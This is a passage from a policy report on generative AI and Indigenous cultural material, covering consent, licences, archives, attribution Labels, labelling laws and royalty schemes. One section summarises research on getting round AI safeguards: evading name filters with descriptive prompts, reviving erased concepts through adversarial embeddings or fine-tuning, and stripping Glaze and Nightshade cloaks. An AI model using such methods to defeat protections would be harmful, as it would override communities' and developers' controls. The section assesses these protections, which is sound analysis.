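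A community can limit its consent to particular purposes. A choir, for example, might allow its recordings in a children's language app but not in a film-music generator. The choir can set this limit in a contract, and having a separate model for each purpose makes the limit easier to check. Hutiri and colleagues propose adding a check each time someone uses a model. A program would compare the user's request with the rights-holders' conditions and refuse it unless they had given permission. This could block a request to use wedding songs in an advert but allow the same songs in a lesson.

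The proposal comes from Sony AI, part of a group with a large music catalogue. It suits record companies better than villages because it requires a rights-holder on file, and an old song may not have one. Users can also lie about their purpose. If a developer lets people download the weights, those people can run the model without the check.

### Te Hiku Media and its licence

The best-documented community-run AI project is a speech project at Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand with about 30 years of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Keoni Mahelona, who works on its technology, lists 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio since November 2014 and about 1,600 archive recordings (Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* gives around 1,000 hours of digitised recordings, so the two hour counts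 presumably cover different things.

To train a speech recogniser, Te Hiku also needed people to read known sentences aloud. It collected over 300 hours of speech in ten days through an app, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that about 2,500 people took part, or roughly seven minutes each. The resulting model transcribes te reo with 92 per cent accuracy and mixed Māori and English speech with 82 per cent. Those figures come from the blog of Nvidia, whose chips Te Hiku used, but they are plausible for a project of this size. The ten-day collection also shows that a community can gather data quickly if people trust whoever is asking.

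People who contribute data to Te Hiku Media keep ownership of it. Te Hiku's tools come under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, which forbids uses such as discrimination. The *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription tool, Kaituhi, also forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models, so a company may not use it to turn hours of scraped Māori radio into training data. Papa Reo's *Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku's language tools for other developers, grants access to people whose intentions align with Māori customs and values.

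A company's lawyers would find that last condition worryingly vague, and Te Hiku describes the licence as a work in progress that it will change as it sees fit. There seems to be no reported court case about the licence. But Te Hiku offers the tools as an online service, so it can refuse an applicant or cut off a user without asking a court to interpret the licence. Azin and colleagues note that it has also turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings.

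Few communities could afford to copy this. Mahelona explains that money from a treaty claim over 4G radio spectrum paid for the speech research. A smaller project, which built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, had to rely on donations. Computer scientist Te Taka Keegan and colleagues made the voice from thousands of sentences that one local expert read aloud, according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future*. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that a Wellington company donated web hosting and computing power to run the model for a year, after which someone will have to pay for them.

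Large companies can also hand over some control. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* names the Māori Language Commission as the first guardian of the list of Māori words behind the Maps voice.

All of these projects concern language. People who gladly read out sentences to help children learn te reo might not contribute a lament or a carving design, and a speech recogniser doesn't compete with singers for work.

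### Consent in music, art and archives

The closest musical example is *The Call*, an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst that involved 15 British choirs. The Serpentine gallery in London set up the Choral Data Trust for the exhibition. The project recorded a dataset specifically for AI training, appointed a data steward and let outside partners train models. It was designed around consent and gave the singers control of the recordings. But Perry and colleagues point out that although the choirs consented to training, they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition.

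In visual art, the TRANSFER Data Trust is a cooperative that artists formed when their gallery dissolved in 2023. Each studio keeps its own archive, with linked backups at other studios, and members vote every quarter on who looks after the system. Members can withdraw a work from the archive, but Perry and colleagues find no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model that has already trained on it. Neither trust represents a community with inherited rules about its songs or designs.

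Archives that restrict access have more experience with such rules. In 2007, Warumungu people in Tennant Creek, in central Australia, and the scholar Kimberly Christen launched a digital archive called Mukurtu. A member's family, gender and ritual standing can determine which photographs and recordings they can see. Mukurtu later became free software, and the Karuk Tribe of California uses it for its digital library. A login page keeps out ordinary crawlers as well as strangers, so the archive protects songs and pictures from AI training, although its designers had other purposes. The software costs nothing, but someone has to sort thousands of items and answer requests, and the archive can't recall copies that a museum has already put online.

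Another case involving language is that of the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which works on a family of Indigenous languages in North America. Azin and colleagues write that the project has strict policies against unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. They don't report whether the repositories complied. A repository can easily delete a dictionary file, but it can't delete the copies people have downloaded or the models they have trained.

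### The data commons of 2026

UNESCO, Microsoft and the GovLab, a research centre at New York University, are promoting data commons, in which a community collectively decides who may use its data and how. Their incubator for Indigenous languages and culture took applications from June to August 2026. It offers five or six teams half a year of training and mentoring, according to the GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, after which the teams present proposals to possible funders. The incubator does not create data commons, so its best result this year would be a few good funding applications. A broader competition in 2025 attracted more than 175 entries, which suggests demand far exceeds the places available.

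The programme requires applicants to show some community support. According to the application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, non-Indigenous applicants must provide a letter from the community they work with. Other evidence can include an agreement with an Indigenous governing body or proof of a free, prior and informed consent process. But the programme also accepts vetting by an expert recognised by the steering committee, and an expert can't consent on a community's behalf.

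The partners discussed the idea with Indigenous leaders and funders in New York on 22 September, and UNESCO published its conclusions a month later. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) stresses that the initiative is a dialogue and a training programme, not a binding framework, and that a technology company takes part alongside the communities that should set the terms.

In September, the Gates Foundation announced a much larger effort, a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in underrepresented languages (Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). The coalition hopes to reach more than three billion people in five years. The partners promise in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* to gather data with consent, but also to open non-proprietary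 data to every builder. A community that agrees to let a health app use its data may not want every builder to have it. Much will depend on what counts as non-proprietary, since old songs and stories usually have no legal owner.

One partner, the Mozilla Data Collective, runs a platform where communities share datasets on terms they set. This approach could reconcile the coalition's two promises, but Pollard reports that the coalition is still working out its governance.

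### Material that is already public

For much traditional material, it is too late to ask for informed consent first, because research institutions began to require it only recently. The University of British Columbia's *AI Reflections* (2025) describes how people published earlier material, libraries digitised it, and crawlers could then collect whatever was openly accessible. No one had to ask the people it came from at any of these stages.

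In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Its technical paper lists 1,381 hours labelled as Māori, several times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in ten days. Members of Te Hiku's team criticised OpenAI for training on the language without Māori involvement. The Māori audio made up about 0.2 per cent of the total, so leaving it out would hardly have affected Whisper's performance in English. A community with a small share of the data can't expect to gain much bargaining power by threatening to withhold it, unless a developer specifically wants its tradition.

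Asking for consent now still has some value. A developer can exclude old field tapes from its next model's training data, and an archive can close a collection that it should never have opened. But if an archive closes a collection of songs in 2026, developers who copied it in 2023 still have an advantage over those who wait for permission.

### What withdrawal can achieve

Removing a recording from a dataset is the easiest step and has the least effect on existing models. LAION withdrew its lists of image links in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in them. It reissued the lists in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. This didn't change models already trained on the old lists, and anyone who had saved those lists could still use them. Removal therefore helps with future models if their developers use the new version.

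A prompt filter, which blocks certain requests or checks the results before the user sees them, can take effect within days. In March 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's image generator refuse requests that name a living artist's style, but continued to allow the broader styles of studios. That distinction works against communities, because a clan's style belongs to many people, some of them long dead.

Filters on names are also easy to avoid. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that "videogame, plumber" was enough to make image generators draw Nintendo's Mario. Similarly, a filter on "Wandjina" wouldn't stop a user who described a white face with large eyes, no mouth and a halo. A check on the finished picture would catch more of these images, but its operator would need examples of the sacred designs, which the custodians might not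 want to hand over. The check would also have to allow the custodians' own requests.

Removing a concept from a trained model goes further, because it changes the weights. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues retrain an image generator briefly so that a name no longer steers it towards the concept. When the prompt contains the name, the model learns to predict this:

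*new prediction = old prediction without the name − η × (old prediction with the name − old prediction without it)*

The part in brackets is what the name used to add. The number η sets how strongly the training pushes the model in the opposite direction. The method needs no examples of the concept and takes far less computation than training a new model.

However, erasure leaves much of what the model learned about a concept in place. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven erasure methods. Without changing the model's weights, they searched for an artificial "word", a list of numbers that no user could type, that would bring the erased concept back, and they at least partly succeeded against all seven. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unrelated,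 harmless pictures could also revive an erased concept. *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (2025), by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, therefore separates methods that only interfere with how the model is guided toward a concept from those that make the model itself less likely to generate it. A community can't tell which of these has happened just by typing the name of its tradition and seeing no result.

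Erasure might work reasonably well on a hosted service, where users can't insert artificial words or fine-tune the model unless the developer lets them. If the model's weights can be downloaded, one determined person can undo the erasure and share the result. These tests used open image generators that are now old, and researchers have paid much less attention to music generators. A choir should ask for a demonstration on the actual model before accepting a promise that it will "forget" a song.

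The only complete way to remove the recordings' influence is to retrain the model from scratch without them, using training data that contains no output from the old model. This is expensive. Stability AI's founder put the computing cost of the first Stable Diffusion at about US$600,000, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than US$100 million. No developer is likely to spend that much for one village unless a court orders it. However, a developer can leave the recordings out of its next scheduled model at almost no cost, and this is usually the most realistic request.

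Even retraining a model completely may not stop imitation, because the new model could learn the same style from tourists' photographs or other people's covers. If a generator needs a few hundred pictures to imitate a style, as Verma and colleagues estimate, removing 150 of 300 pictures could make the imitation noticeably worse, but removing 150 of 5,000 would probably change nothing.

### What cloaking tools can do

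Artists who don't trust developers to honour a refusal can alter their files. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture's pixels so that an AI model's encoder represents it as closer to a different style, though it looks almost the same to people. In *Glaze* (2023), Shan, Cryan and colleagues reported that the program disrupted imitation in more than 92 per cent of cases under normal conditions.

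Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024) that simple methods, such as enlarging the picture with ordinary software, removed much of the protection provided by Glaze and two similar tools. An artist can't update the cloak on copies that others have already downloaded, so a single new attack exposes all of them. Cloaking may still deter someone who wants a quick style model and doesn't know these methods. But it doesn't protect uncloaked copies, and for most traditions nearly all copies are uncloaked.

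Nightshade, from the same laboratory, alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns something false. Its developers needed fewer than 100 altered pictures to corrupt one concept in a version of Stable Diffusion. But a later program, LightShed, identified Nightshade's changes with 99.98 per cent accuracy and removed them. Communities have another reason to be wary of Nightshade, because if it succeeded with bark painting, the generator would produce something else under that name, which tradition-holders already complain about.

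HarmonyCloak (2025) applies a related idea to music. It adds noise that listeners can barely hear, chosen to keep the model's training error on each song low so that the model learns little from it. A community would need to add the noise before releasing a recording, so the method can't protect recordings that an archive has already put online. The noise also protects only the file it is added to, so a model could still learn the song from a new recording of someone else singing it.

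### Where the principles have force

CARE and OCAP are voluntary. The Australian Research Data Commons, which runs data services for researchers, tells people who work with Indigenous data that they "should consider applying" CARE (ARDC's *CARE Principles*). A scraping company can ignore that advice. But the principles become binding on anyone who accepts them in return for money, access or a permit.

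A contract is the simplest way to do this. Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, from the region of New Zealand where Te Hiku is based, provides that cultural and spatial data remain the exclusive intellectual property of the Māori people concerned. Calling the data intellectual property can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise, but the agreement still binds whoever signs it. A mapping contractor that signed it and passed the data to an AI developer would be in breach, but the developer might not be, because it signed nothing.

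Canada's federal research agencies require the universities they fund to follow a joint ethics policy. Its chapter on research involving First Nations, Inuit and Métis people discusses OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). The policy often requires researchers to involve the community, but not when the research relies only on publicly available information, which is what most AI training sets start from.

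Researchers in Nunavut, in northern Canada, need a licence from a public institute. Azin and colleagues obtained one, along with approval from their university's ethics board. But they ran their software on 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages, and left the community's check of the results for later. Their Inuit partners shaped the categories, but the people whose knowledge appears in the documents had no comparable say over each use of it. A company in California that scraped the same documents would probably not need a licence.

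First Nations can also make their own rules. The First Nations Information Governance Centre reports that communities have passed privacy laws, set up committees to review research and signed data-sharing agreements. Archives can set rules too, through their conditions of access. In 2018, the Society of American Archivists endorsed protocols under which archives consult Native American communities about sensitive material. The protocols are voluntary for archives, but researchers must accept an archive's terms to use its collections.

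Regulators have the strongest remedy, which is to order a company to delete its models, though they have used it for other reasons. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures, because the company had misled its users. A developer that promised a choir that it would limit its use of their recordings, and then broke that promise, might face a similar order. A developer that promised nothing would be safer, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to ask for consent.

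In December 2025, Canada's Assembly of First Nations called for strict federal rules on AI that follow OCAP, with transparency about how developers build their systems and compensation for the use of First Nations' data and knowledge. Its resolution, *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also set a deadline of December 2026 for the assembly's own national strategy. The assembly can use the resolution to instruct its staff but not the Canadian government. It had no seat on the government's AI task force.

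## Naming the source community

A community that can't stop a developer from using its songs may still want the developer to credit it. A credit costs far less than a licence or retraining, so developers have less reason to refuse. But people use "attribution" to mean three different things.

| Kind of attribution | Example | Uses it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Source credit, for an item in a dataset | A training set lists a recording as a Passamaquoddy song and names the singer | Copying into a training set (use 1) |
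| Influence credit, for a generated work | A generated track comes with a note that the model learned from Ewe and Wolof drummers | Imitating a style (use 2); reproducing a particular song (use 3) |
| Origin disclaimer, for buyers | A print carries the words "No Aboriginal artist made this" | Presenting output as the community's own (use 4) |

A seller can write an honest disclaimer without knowing anything about the training set. An influence credit is much harder to write, because nobody can name the people behind a track if the training set lists only file numbers. An accurate credit may also name someone unexpected. For ChatGPT's Ngunnawal goannas, it would probably have gone to desert painters.

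### Labels and Notices

Local Contexts, a non-profit incorporated in the Navajo Nation, runs the best-known system for crediting source communities. Communities attach Labels to material that comes from them, while archives, museums and researchers attach Notices to material they hold.

A Traditional Knowledge (TK) Label has an icon, a title, a description and a permanent identifier. The community can rewrite or translate the title and description, but the icon stays the same everywhere so that people recognise it. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 Labels, including a set for plants and other biological material. The Labels are grouped into provenance (whom the material comes from), protocols (the community's rules for sharing it) and permissions (what outsiders may do with it).

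A Notice is mostly a placeholder for Labels that the community can add later. For example, an archive that doesn't know whose song it holds can post an "Attribution Incomplete" Notice. According to Local Contexts, the archive doesn't need the community's approval for this, because the Notice only indicates that someone may have rights. But Notices about the physical care of sensitive objects require consultation first.

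Labels and Notices have no legal force of their own, which causes problems when a Label conflicts with a copyright licence. For example, an archive might release a recording under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it with credit, and the community might then add a Label reserving it for community use. Anderson and colleagues recommend that the parties discuss it, but an AI developer's lawyers would presumably follow the licence.

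### The Passamaquoddy cylinders

In March 1890, the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes spent three days in Calais, Maine, trying out a wax-cylinder phonograph. He filled 36 cylinders with songs, stories and words, mostly from two Passamaquoddy men, Peter Selmore and Noel Joseph. The 31 that survive are the oldest ethnographic field recordings known to exist, according to the Library of Congress' *Ancestral Voices*.

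The cylinders went to a Harvard museum and then, in the 1970s, to the Library of Congress. The Passamaquoddy learned about them only in the 1980s. According to the office of the Maine Secretary of State, some sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, had by then been open to the public for years. The catalogue listed the cylinders under Fewkes's name, with Harvard as the rights holder.

In 2015, the Library made much clearer digital copies. It returned the recordings to the tribe without asking for information in exchange. Elders listened, identified people and corrected the descriptions. Fewkes had logged one song as unidentified, and a later description called it a war song. On the tribe's site, Passamaquoddy People's *1890 Passamaquoddy Phonograph Recordings*, the song now bears the name of Chief Francis Joseph Neptune.

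The tribe then decided what to share. For over 70 per cent of the recordings, elders and speakers agreed to educational use, provided that the records included Passamaquoddy names and nobody used the songs commercially. The catalogue entry for one cylinder, the Library of Congress' *Passamaquoddy numerals from 1 to 20*, shows the result. On it, Joseph counts, recites a rhyme and the days of the week, and sings a funeral song. The entry carries three Labels:

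- *Elihtasik* ("how it is done"): users should give the correct Passamaquoddy attribution.
- *Ekehkimkewey* ("educational"): people may share the material for teaching.
- *Ma yut monuwasiw* ("this is not sold"): outsiders should not profit from it.

The Library had to add a place for Labels to its catalogue format, which it can now use for any other collection. Anderson and colleagues report that this was quick compared with building the relationship, which took a few years.

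The citations that the same page generates automatically still list Fewkes as the author, with Joseph as the performer. The tribe appears only in the title.

The recordings are in the public domain, so in the United States a company could train a commercial music generator on them without infringing copyright. The non-commercial Label would make it clear to the company that the Passamaquoddy objected, but they couldn't enforce the Label in court.

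### How many communities use Labels

In late November 2026, Local Contexts' *Grounding Indigenous Rights* counted 51 communities, 58 institutions and 194 researchers in 34 countries as users of its Hub, the web portal for creating Labels and Notices. That is a small share of the communities that might want Labels, since the United States alone recognises more than 570 tribes. The figures don't show how many songs or pictures carry a Label. A single user can also account for a lot of material. For example, the Smithsonian's National Museum of the American Indian applies the Notices on physical care to 50,000 items.

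Preparing Labels can take a community weeks or months of work. When Local Contexts opened a fund to support this work in December 2025, it reported that communities had repeatedly named capacity as their greatest barrier. The fund's goal for its first week was US$5,000, enough to pay one archivist for only a short time.

### The IEEE recommended practice

IEEE, the engineers' association whose standards include Wi-Fi, now has an active standard for recording where Indigenous data comes from, IEEE 2890-2025. IEEE approved it on 10 September 2025 and published it on 14 November, more than five years after the project began (IEEE, 2025).

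The document sets out what a provenance record should contain and how to embed it digitally, so that people can still identify the data years later and, where appropriate, share benefits from it. The document covers old collections as well as new data, according to Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025). It also counts AI systems among the "data actors" that handle data, but holds the people in charge of those systems responsible.

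A developer that followed the IEEE recommended practice would know which people each of its recordings came from. But a recommended practice uses "should" rather than "shall", so following it is voluntary unless a contract, funder or law requires it. An archive could require it in its terms of access. The practice is also about data, so a developer could document its training set perfectly and still release tracks with no credit.

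### Where the names get lost

Perry and colleagues describe Labels as metadata that travels with the data and restricts its later use. That is true only if everyone who copies the data copies the Label too. Suppose a developer scrapes Noel Joseph's cylinder for a music generator:

1. In the archive, the Labels sit in the catalogue entry. The audio file itself may contain none of them.
2. The scraper saves the audio and perhaps the title. "Passamaquoddy" survives because it is in the title, but "this is not sold" doesn't.
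3. The developer cuts the recording into short clips and has software caption them. The caption might read "man speaking, heavy crackle", and now the name has gone as well.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights a little for each clip, without keeping a list of which clip changed what.
5. The generator produces a new file. Any information attached to it concerns the generator.
6. Another developer trains on that file, and even a full list of its training data would no longer lead back to the cylinder.

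A hole in the wax causes loud pops about two minutes into the cylinder recording. If the model memorised the clip, its output might reproduce those pops even if no written mention of the Passamaquoddy remained.

The loss is easiest to prevent at the second step, where the developer could save each Label's identifier with the audio. A million 50-character identifiers take up about 50 megabytes, as much as five minutes of CD-quality sound. A live link to the Hub would be better than a saved copy of the text because it would reflect any changes the community made to its conditions.

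Naming the source community is much harder once a model exists. Perry and colleagues point out that it is still possible in principle to work out whose work a model draws on if its dataset records who originated each item, but not if the model was trained on an undocumented scrape. They list models built by merging other models as an open problem.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed the standard through a coalition called C2PA. When a camera or an image generator saves a picture, it can record what made the file, when, and which other files went into it. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the whole record with a digital key. Anyone with the right software can check the signature and the hash.

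Credentials can show how a particular file was made. The digital artist Casey Koyczan, whose animations viewers mistook for AI output, could publish credentials from the animation software. A choir could sign its albums so that listeners could tell them from AI-generated chants. The credential format also accepts custom entries, so a community could include the identifiers of its Labels.

But a valid signature proves only who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, so the record itself can still contain lies. Credentials can list a photograph that someone pasted into a picture, but they don't trace what a model learned from millions of training images. Many websites remove credentials, and a screenshot doesn't keep them. Most genuine photographs of rock art have no credentials either, so their absence from the Wandjina picture would not have shown that it was fake.

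### Recording sources when music is generated

Streaming services and distributors have begun to adopt a song-credit format from the standards body DDEX that records whether AI made the vocals, the instruments or the final mix. The format doesn't cover whose music the AI learned from.

Hutiri and colleagues mention a more ambitious idea, inference-time attribution, which identifies sources when a user requests a track. In one version, the generator works from a few reference recordings chosen for that request and logs them. If a user asks for a wedding song in the style of a village choir, the system might select five of the choir's recordings and save their names with the output.

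The log would be accurate about those five recordings, which is a big improvement on estimating influence afterwards, but it would leave out what the underlying model had already learned. A developer could train the model on 10,000 undocumented field recordings, use five licensed ones as references and credit only those five. The method works best when the developer also discloses its training set.

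The credits would also have to change. Music databases generally have fields for composers and performers, but the composer of an old song is often listed only as "Trad.", so a log that copied this from the album sleeve would not name anyone.

### A prompt for "West African drumming"

Suppose a user types "West African drumming" into a music generator whose developer has, unusually, kept a record of which people each recording came from. An influence estimate of the kind described earlier attributes 24 per cent of the track to Ewe recordings, 22 per cent to Malinke, 18 per cent to Yoruba, 11 per cent to Wolof and 25 per cent to everything else. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and real estimates are probably worse.

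The developer could choose not to name anyone. This avoids any false statement about origin, but it omits the musicians behind about three quarters of the track, and listeners may assume the software invented the rhythms.

A developer whose model copies West African drumming could credit "West African musicians". That would be true but nearly useless, because the region has hundreds of peoples and the developer copied the drumming of only some of them. No one can object, or accept a fee, on behalf of all West Africa. The credit would also encourage the idea that West Africa has a single way of drumming.

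Or it could publish the ranked list, which names actual peoples but suggests more precision than the estimate has. Ewe recordings lead Malinke recordings by 2 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points, so the chance that Ewe recordings mattered more is only about 61 per cent. The chance that they mattered more than Wolof recordings, which are 13 points behind, is about 97 per cent.

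Listeners could also misunderstand an accurate ranking. Han and colleagues found that a recording can influence a track that sounds nothing like it. If the generator put Malinke djembe strokes over an Ewe bell pattern, someone who read "Ewe, 24 per cent" might think they had heard Ewe music.

An alphabetical list with a disclaimer is probably the best available option: "AI-generated. The model trained on Ewe, Malinke, Wolof and Yoruba recordings, among others. None of the recorded musicians played on this track or approved it." The list could still name a people whose recordings had little influence on the track, but it would mislead listeners less than the ranking.

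### When a credit does harm

Some communities would rather not be named. If a shop labels an AI-generated print "inspired by Yolngu art", buyers may wrongly assume that Yolngu artists approved it or earned something from it, even if the shop meant the credit as a courtesy. The developer or seller then gains from the community's reputation as well as its designs.

Adding a disclaimer, as in the drumming example, helps, though many buyers will see the name and skip the rest. Creative Commons licences offer a better model. They bar users from implying that the licensor endorses them, and the licensor can ask a user to remove the credit where that is reasonably practicable. A community with no copyright can't rely on those terms, but a developer could promise it the same protections.

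Attribution is only the second of five steps that Anderson and colleagues set out for institutions: acknowledgment, attribution, authorship, access and authority. Authority means that the community takes part in decisions about the material. A developer that credits a people but never consults them falls well short of that standard. The Passamaquoddy credits don't have this problem, because the tribe consented to the online collection and worded the Labels itself.

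A credit can also expose restricted material. "Funeral song, recorded in 1978", followed by a village's name, gives a listener enough information to find the tape. Communities write the text of their Labels, so they can limit this risk by leaving out details. They can also keep an entry on the Hub private, which prevents anyone from embedding its Notices elsewhere. An archive can display a Label while keeping the recording closed.

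None of this helps much once a restricted song is in a training set. A developer that finds one there should remove it from future training, talk to its keepers, and not publish a credit without their agreement.

### What labelling laws require

Several governments now require labels on AI output. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generators to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market get some extra time. People who publish deepfakes in the course of their work must also disclose them. The act's definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles existing people, objects or places and would falsely appear authentic. The Wandjina cliff painting might qualify, but a new chant that doesn't imitate a particular singer probably wouldn't.

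China has required visible or audible labels since September 2025, along with hidden ones that identify the service provider. California's law, in force since August 2026, requires generators with more than a million monthly users to embed the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier in images, video and audio.

None of these laws requires anyone to name the tradition behind an output. The closest is a New Zealand statute that predates generative AI and requires attribution for a single haka. Lawmakers could easily add source communities to the information that California already requires, but developers could name them only if they had kept the names when they copied the recordings.

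An "AI-generated" label also doesn't show that a picture came from outside the community. An Aboriginal artist who makes a picture of her own country with an image generator gets the same label as a seller abroad who has never met an Aboriginal person, so a buyer still has to ask whether the community had any part in the picture.

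## Paying communities through licences, levies and funds

Crediting a community for its tradition does not bring it any money. The music industry collects small sums from thousands of users and passes them to songwriters, and it began extending this system to AI in 2025, but the system does not cover most traditional songs. None of the new AI licences seems to have paid a community for its tradition, and the public schemes that charge for the use of folklore have collected very little.

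### Why traditional songs drop out

A collecting society licenses music on behalf of its members, who are songwriters and publishers. STIM in Sweden, GEMA in Germany and APRA AMCOS in Australia and New Zealand all work in roughly the same way:

1. A songwriter joins and registers each song, stating who wrote it and in what shares.
2. A radio station buys one licence for the society's whole catalogue, usually for a percentage of its revenue.
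3. The station reports what it played.
4. The society deducts its costs, often between 10 and 20 per cent, and divides the rest by the number and length of plays.
5. It pays each song's share to the people on the registration, or to a sister society abroad.

When a radio station broadcasts a choir singing a song with no known author, the singers may earn something as performers, but nobody receives the songwriter's share.

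Copyright protects an original arrangement of a public-domain song, so collecting societies accept registrations marked "traditional, arranged by". Some pay the arranger the full songwriter's share, and others pay only part of it. In 1964 the British group the Animals had a worldwide hit with the folk song "The House of the Rising Sun". The record credited the arrangement to the organist, Alan Price, so he was the only band member who received songwriting royalties.

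The rule makes sense for a composer who spends a month scoring a lullaby for orchestra, but it pays the last person to change the song and not the people who preserved it. Something similar happened to *Mbube*, although its author, Solomon Linda, was known. Dugeri writes that adapters used minor changes to claim new copyrights, which excluded Linda's descendants from the income.

Generative AI makes arranging much faster. APRA AMCOS's *AI and Music* advises members that they may register an original work they created with the help of AI and list themselves as the composer. A member who uses a generator to rework a village's wedding song and adds enough material of their own could presumably collect the arranger's royalties on it.

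Societies could fix part of this themselves by paying arrangers only for the arrangement and putting the remaining share into a fund for the tradition. Many already set aside up to 10 per cent of some income for cultural and social purposes, so a shared fund wouldn't be new to them. But there is little public record of a society passing the tradition's share to the community a song came from. A general grant for folk music is easier to run, but it may well go to professional performers in the capital.

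Visual artists also have collecting societies. Since 2010, Australia has entitled artists to 5 per cent of the price when a dealer or auction house resells their work for A$1,000 or more. Well over half of the artists paid so far are Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, and the scheme shows that small payments can reach artists in remote places. But the money goes to the painter or the painter's heirs, not to the clan whose design is in the painting.

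### The AI licences of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, STIM licensed music to Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI-generated songs. STIM called this the first such agreement in the world (Desmarais, 2025). AI companies pay licence fees and a share of revenue, according to CDO Magazine. Songwriters earn money both when a company trains on their work and when people consume the output, according to *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies.

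The licence requires a third-party system that traces each output to the works that influenced it. STIM's preferred supplier is Sureel, and STIM says the system makes revenues auditable in real time. But Han and colleagues' tests showed that attribution estimates are still rough, so a society could account for all the revenue and still pay much of it to the wrong people.

The scheme is still small. RTÉ's *Swedish music rights group seeks to pay artists for AI training* describes it as a pilot project, and RouteNote, a music distributor, says it covers only works whose creators have opted in. STIM says it deliberately limited the repertoire while it tests the framework. No figures for payments to songwriters seem to have appeared since. The opt-in rule is good for consent. However, an old song has no registered creator who could opt in, although the arranger of a Swedish fiddle tune probably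 could.

GEMA's *Two components* sets out a German model in which a developer would pay 30 per cent of its net income from a music generator, plus a share of what the generated music earns later, for example as background music in shops. This was an offer that developers had not accepted, although GEMA's court victory over OpenAI has strengthened its bargaining position. The money would go to members of GEMA and its sister societies for songs under copyright.

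Record companies have made their own deals with AI companies. *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup* reports that the Los Angeles company Klay Vision became the first to sign with Sony, Universal and Warner. In late 2025 Universal and Warner also settled lawsuits against the music generator Udio, and Warner settled with Suno. These deals pay whoever owns the recordings. A label that owns an album of village songs may earn money from an AI licence, but the singers' share depends on any contracts they or their grandparents signed.

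An extended collective licence also covers rights-holders who never joined the society, unless they opt out. Nordic countries have used such licences since the 1960s, mainly for broadcasting. Spain's government drafted a decree in late 2024 to allow them for AI training, but withdrew it in January 2025 after artists protested. One of the two options in the Australian papers leaked in September 2026 works in a similar way, and the government there is still consulting. A young village songwriter who has never heard of a collecting society could earn money from this kind of licence, but not for the old songs she learned from her aunt, because those have no rights-holder.

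India has proposed the broadest scheme. In December 2025, a government working paper recommended a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any copyright work they had lawfully accessed, with no right for authors to refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue, at a rate set by a government committee, to a central body that would distribute the money to creators through copyright societies. The government took comments into early 2026, and there seem to be no reports that the scheme has become law.

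At a conference in Delhi in February 2026, the games executive Nicholas Granatino noted that the *Mahabharata* and the *Ramayana* are in the public domain, though parents still tell the stories to their children. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI and the Creative Economy* (2026), he saw this as an opportunity for Indian companies to digitise the epics as training data and build new intellectual property on them. Under the proposed licence, a studio would earn training royalties on a new game based on the *Ramayana*, but the village troupes that have performed the epic for generations would receive none.

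WIPO isn't planning a treaty on AI and copyright to close this gap. Kenichiro Natsume, a WIPO assistant director general, told the same panel that agreement among 194 member states would take too long, and that WIPO would rather look for technical tools that let developers use creators' work and let creators earn money. Such tools help people listed in a rights database.

### What musicians told APRA AMCOS

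Creators have mostly asked for more than money. In 2024, APRA AMCOS commissioned the research company Goldmedia to survey its members about AI. The resulting report concluded from 4,274 responses that members want credit, transparency, consent and fair pay. It also predicted that AI would put 23 per cent of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028, or about A$227 million of a potential A$986 million that year. The forecast excludes any income from AI licences and gives no separate estimate of the loss for First Nations musicians.

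Two smaller surveys asked about AI and culture. Among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander musicians, 89 per cent thought AI could cause cultural appropriation, 67 per cent agreed it makes cultural rights harder to protect, and 83 per cent said it was important for the guardians or owners of cultural property to be able to deal with copyright violations by AI. Among the Māori members, 84 per cent believed AI would make cultural rights harder to protect and 76 per cent thought it could increase appropriation, according to RNZ (2024).

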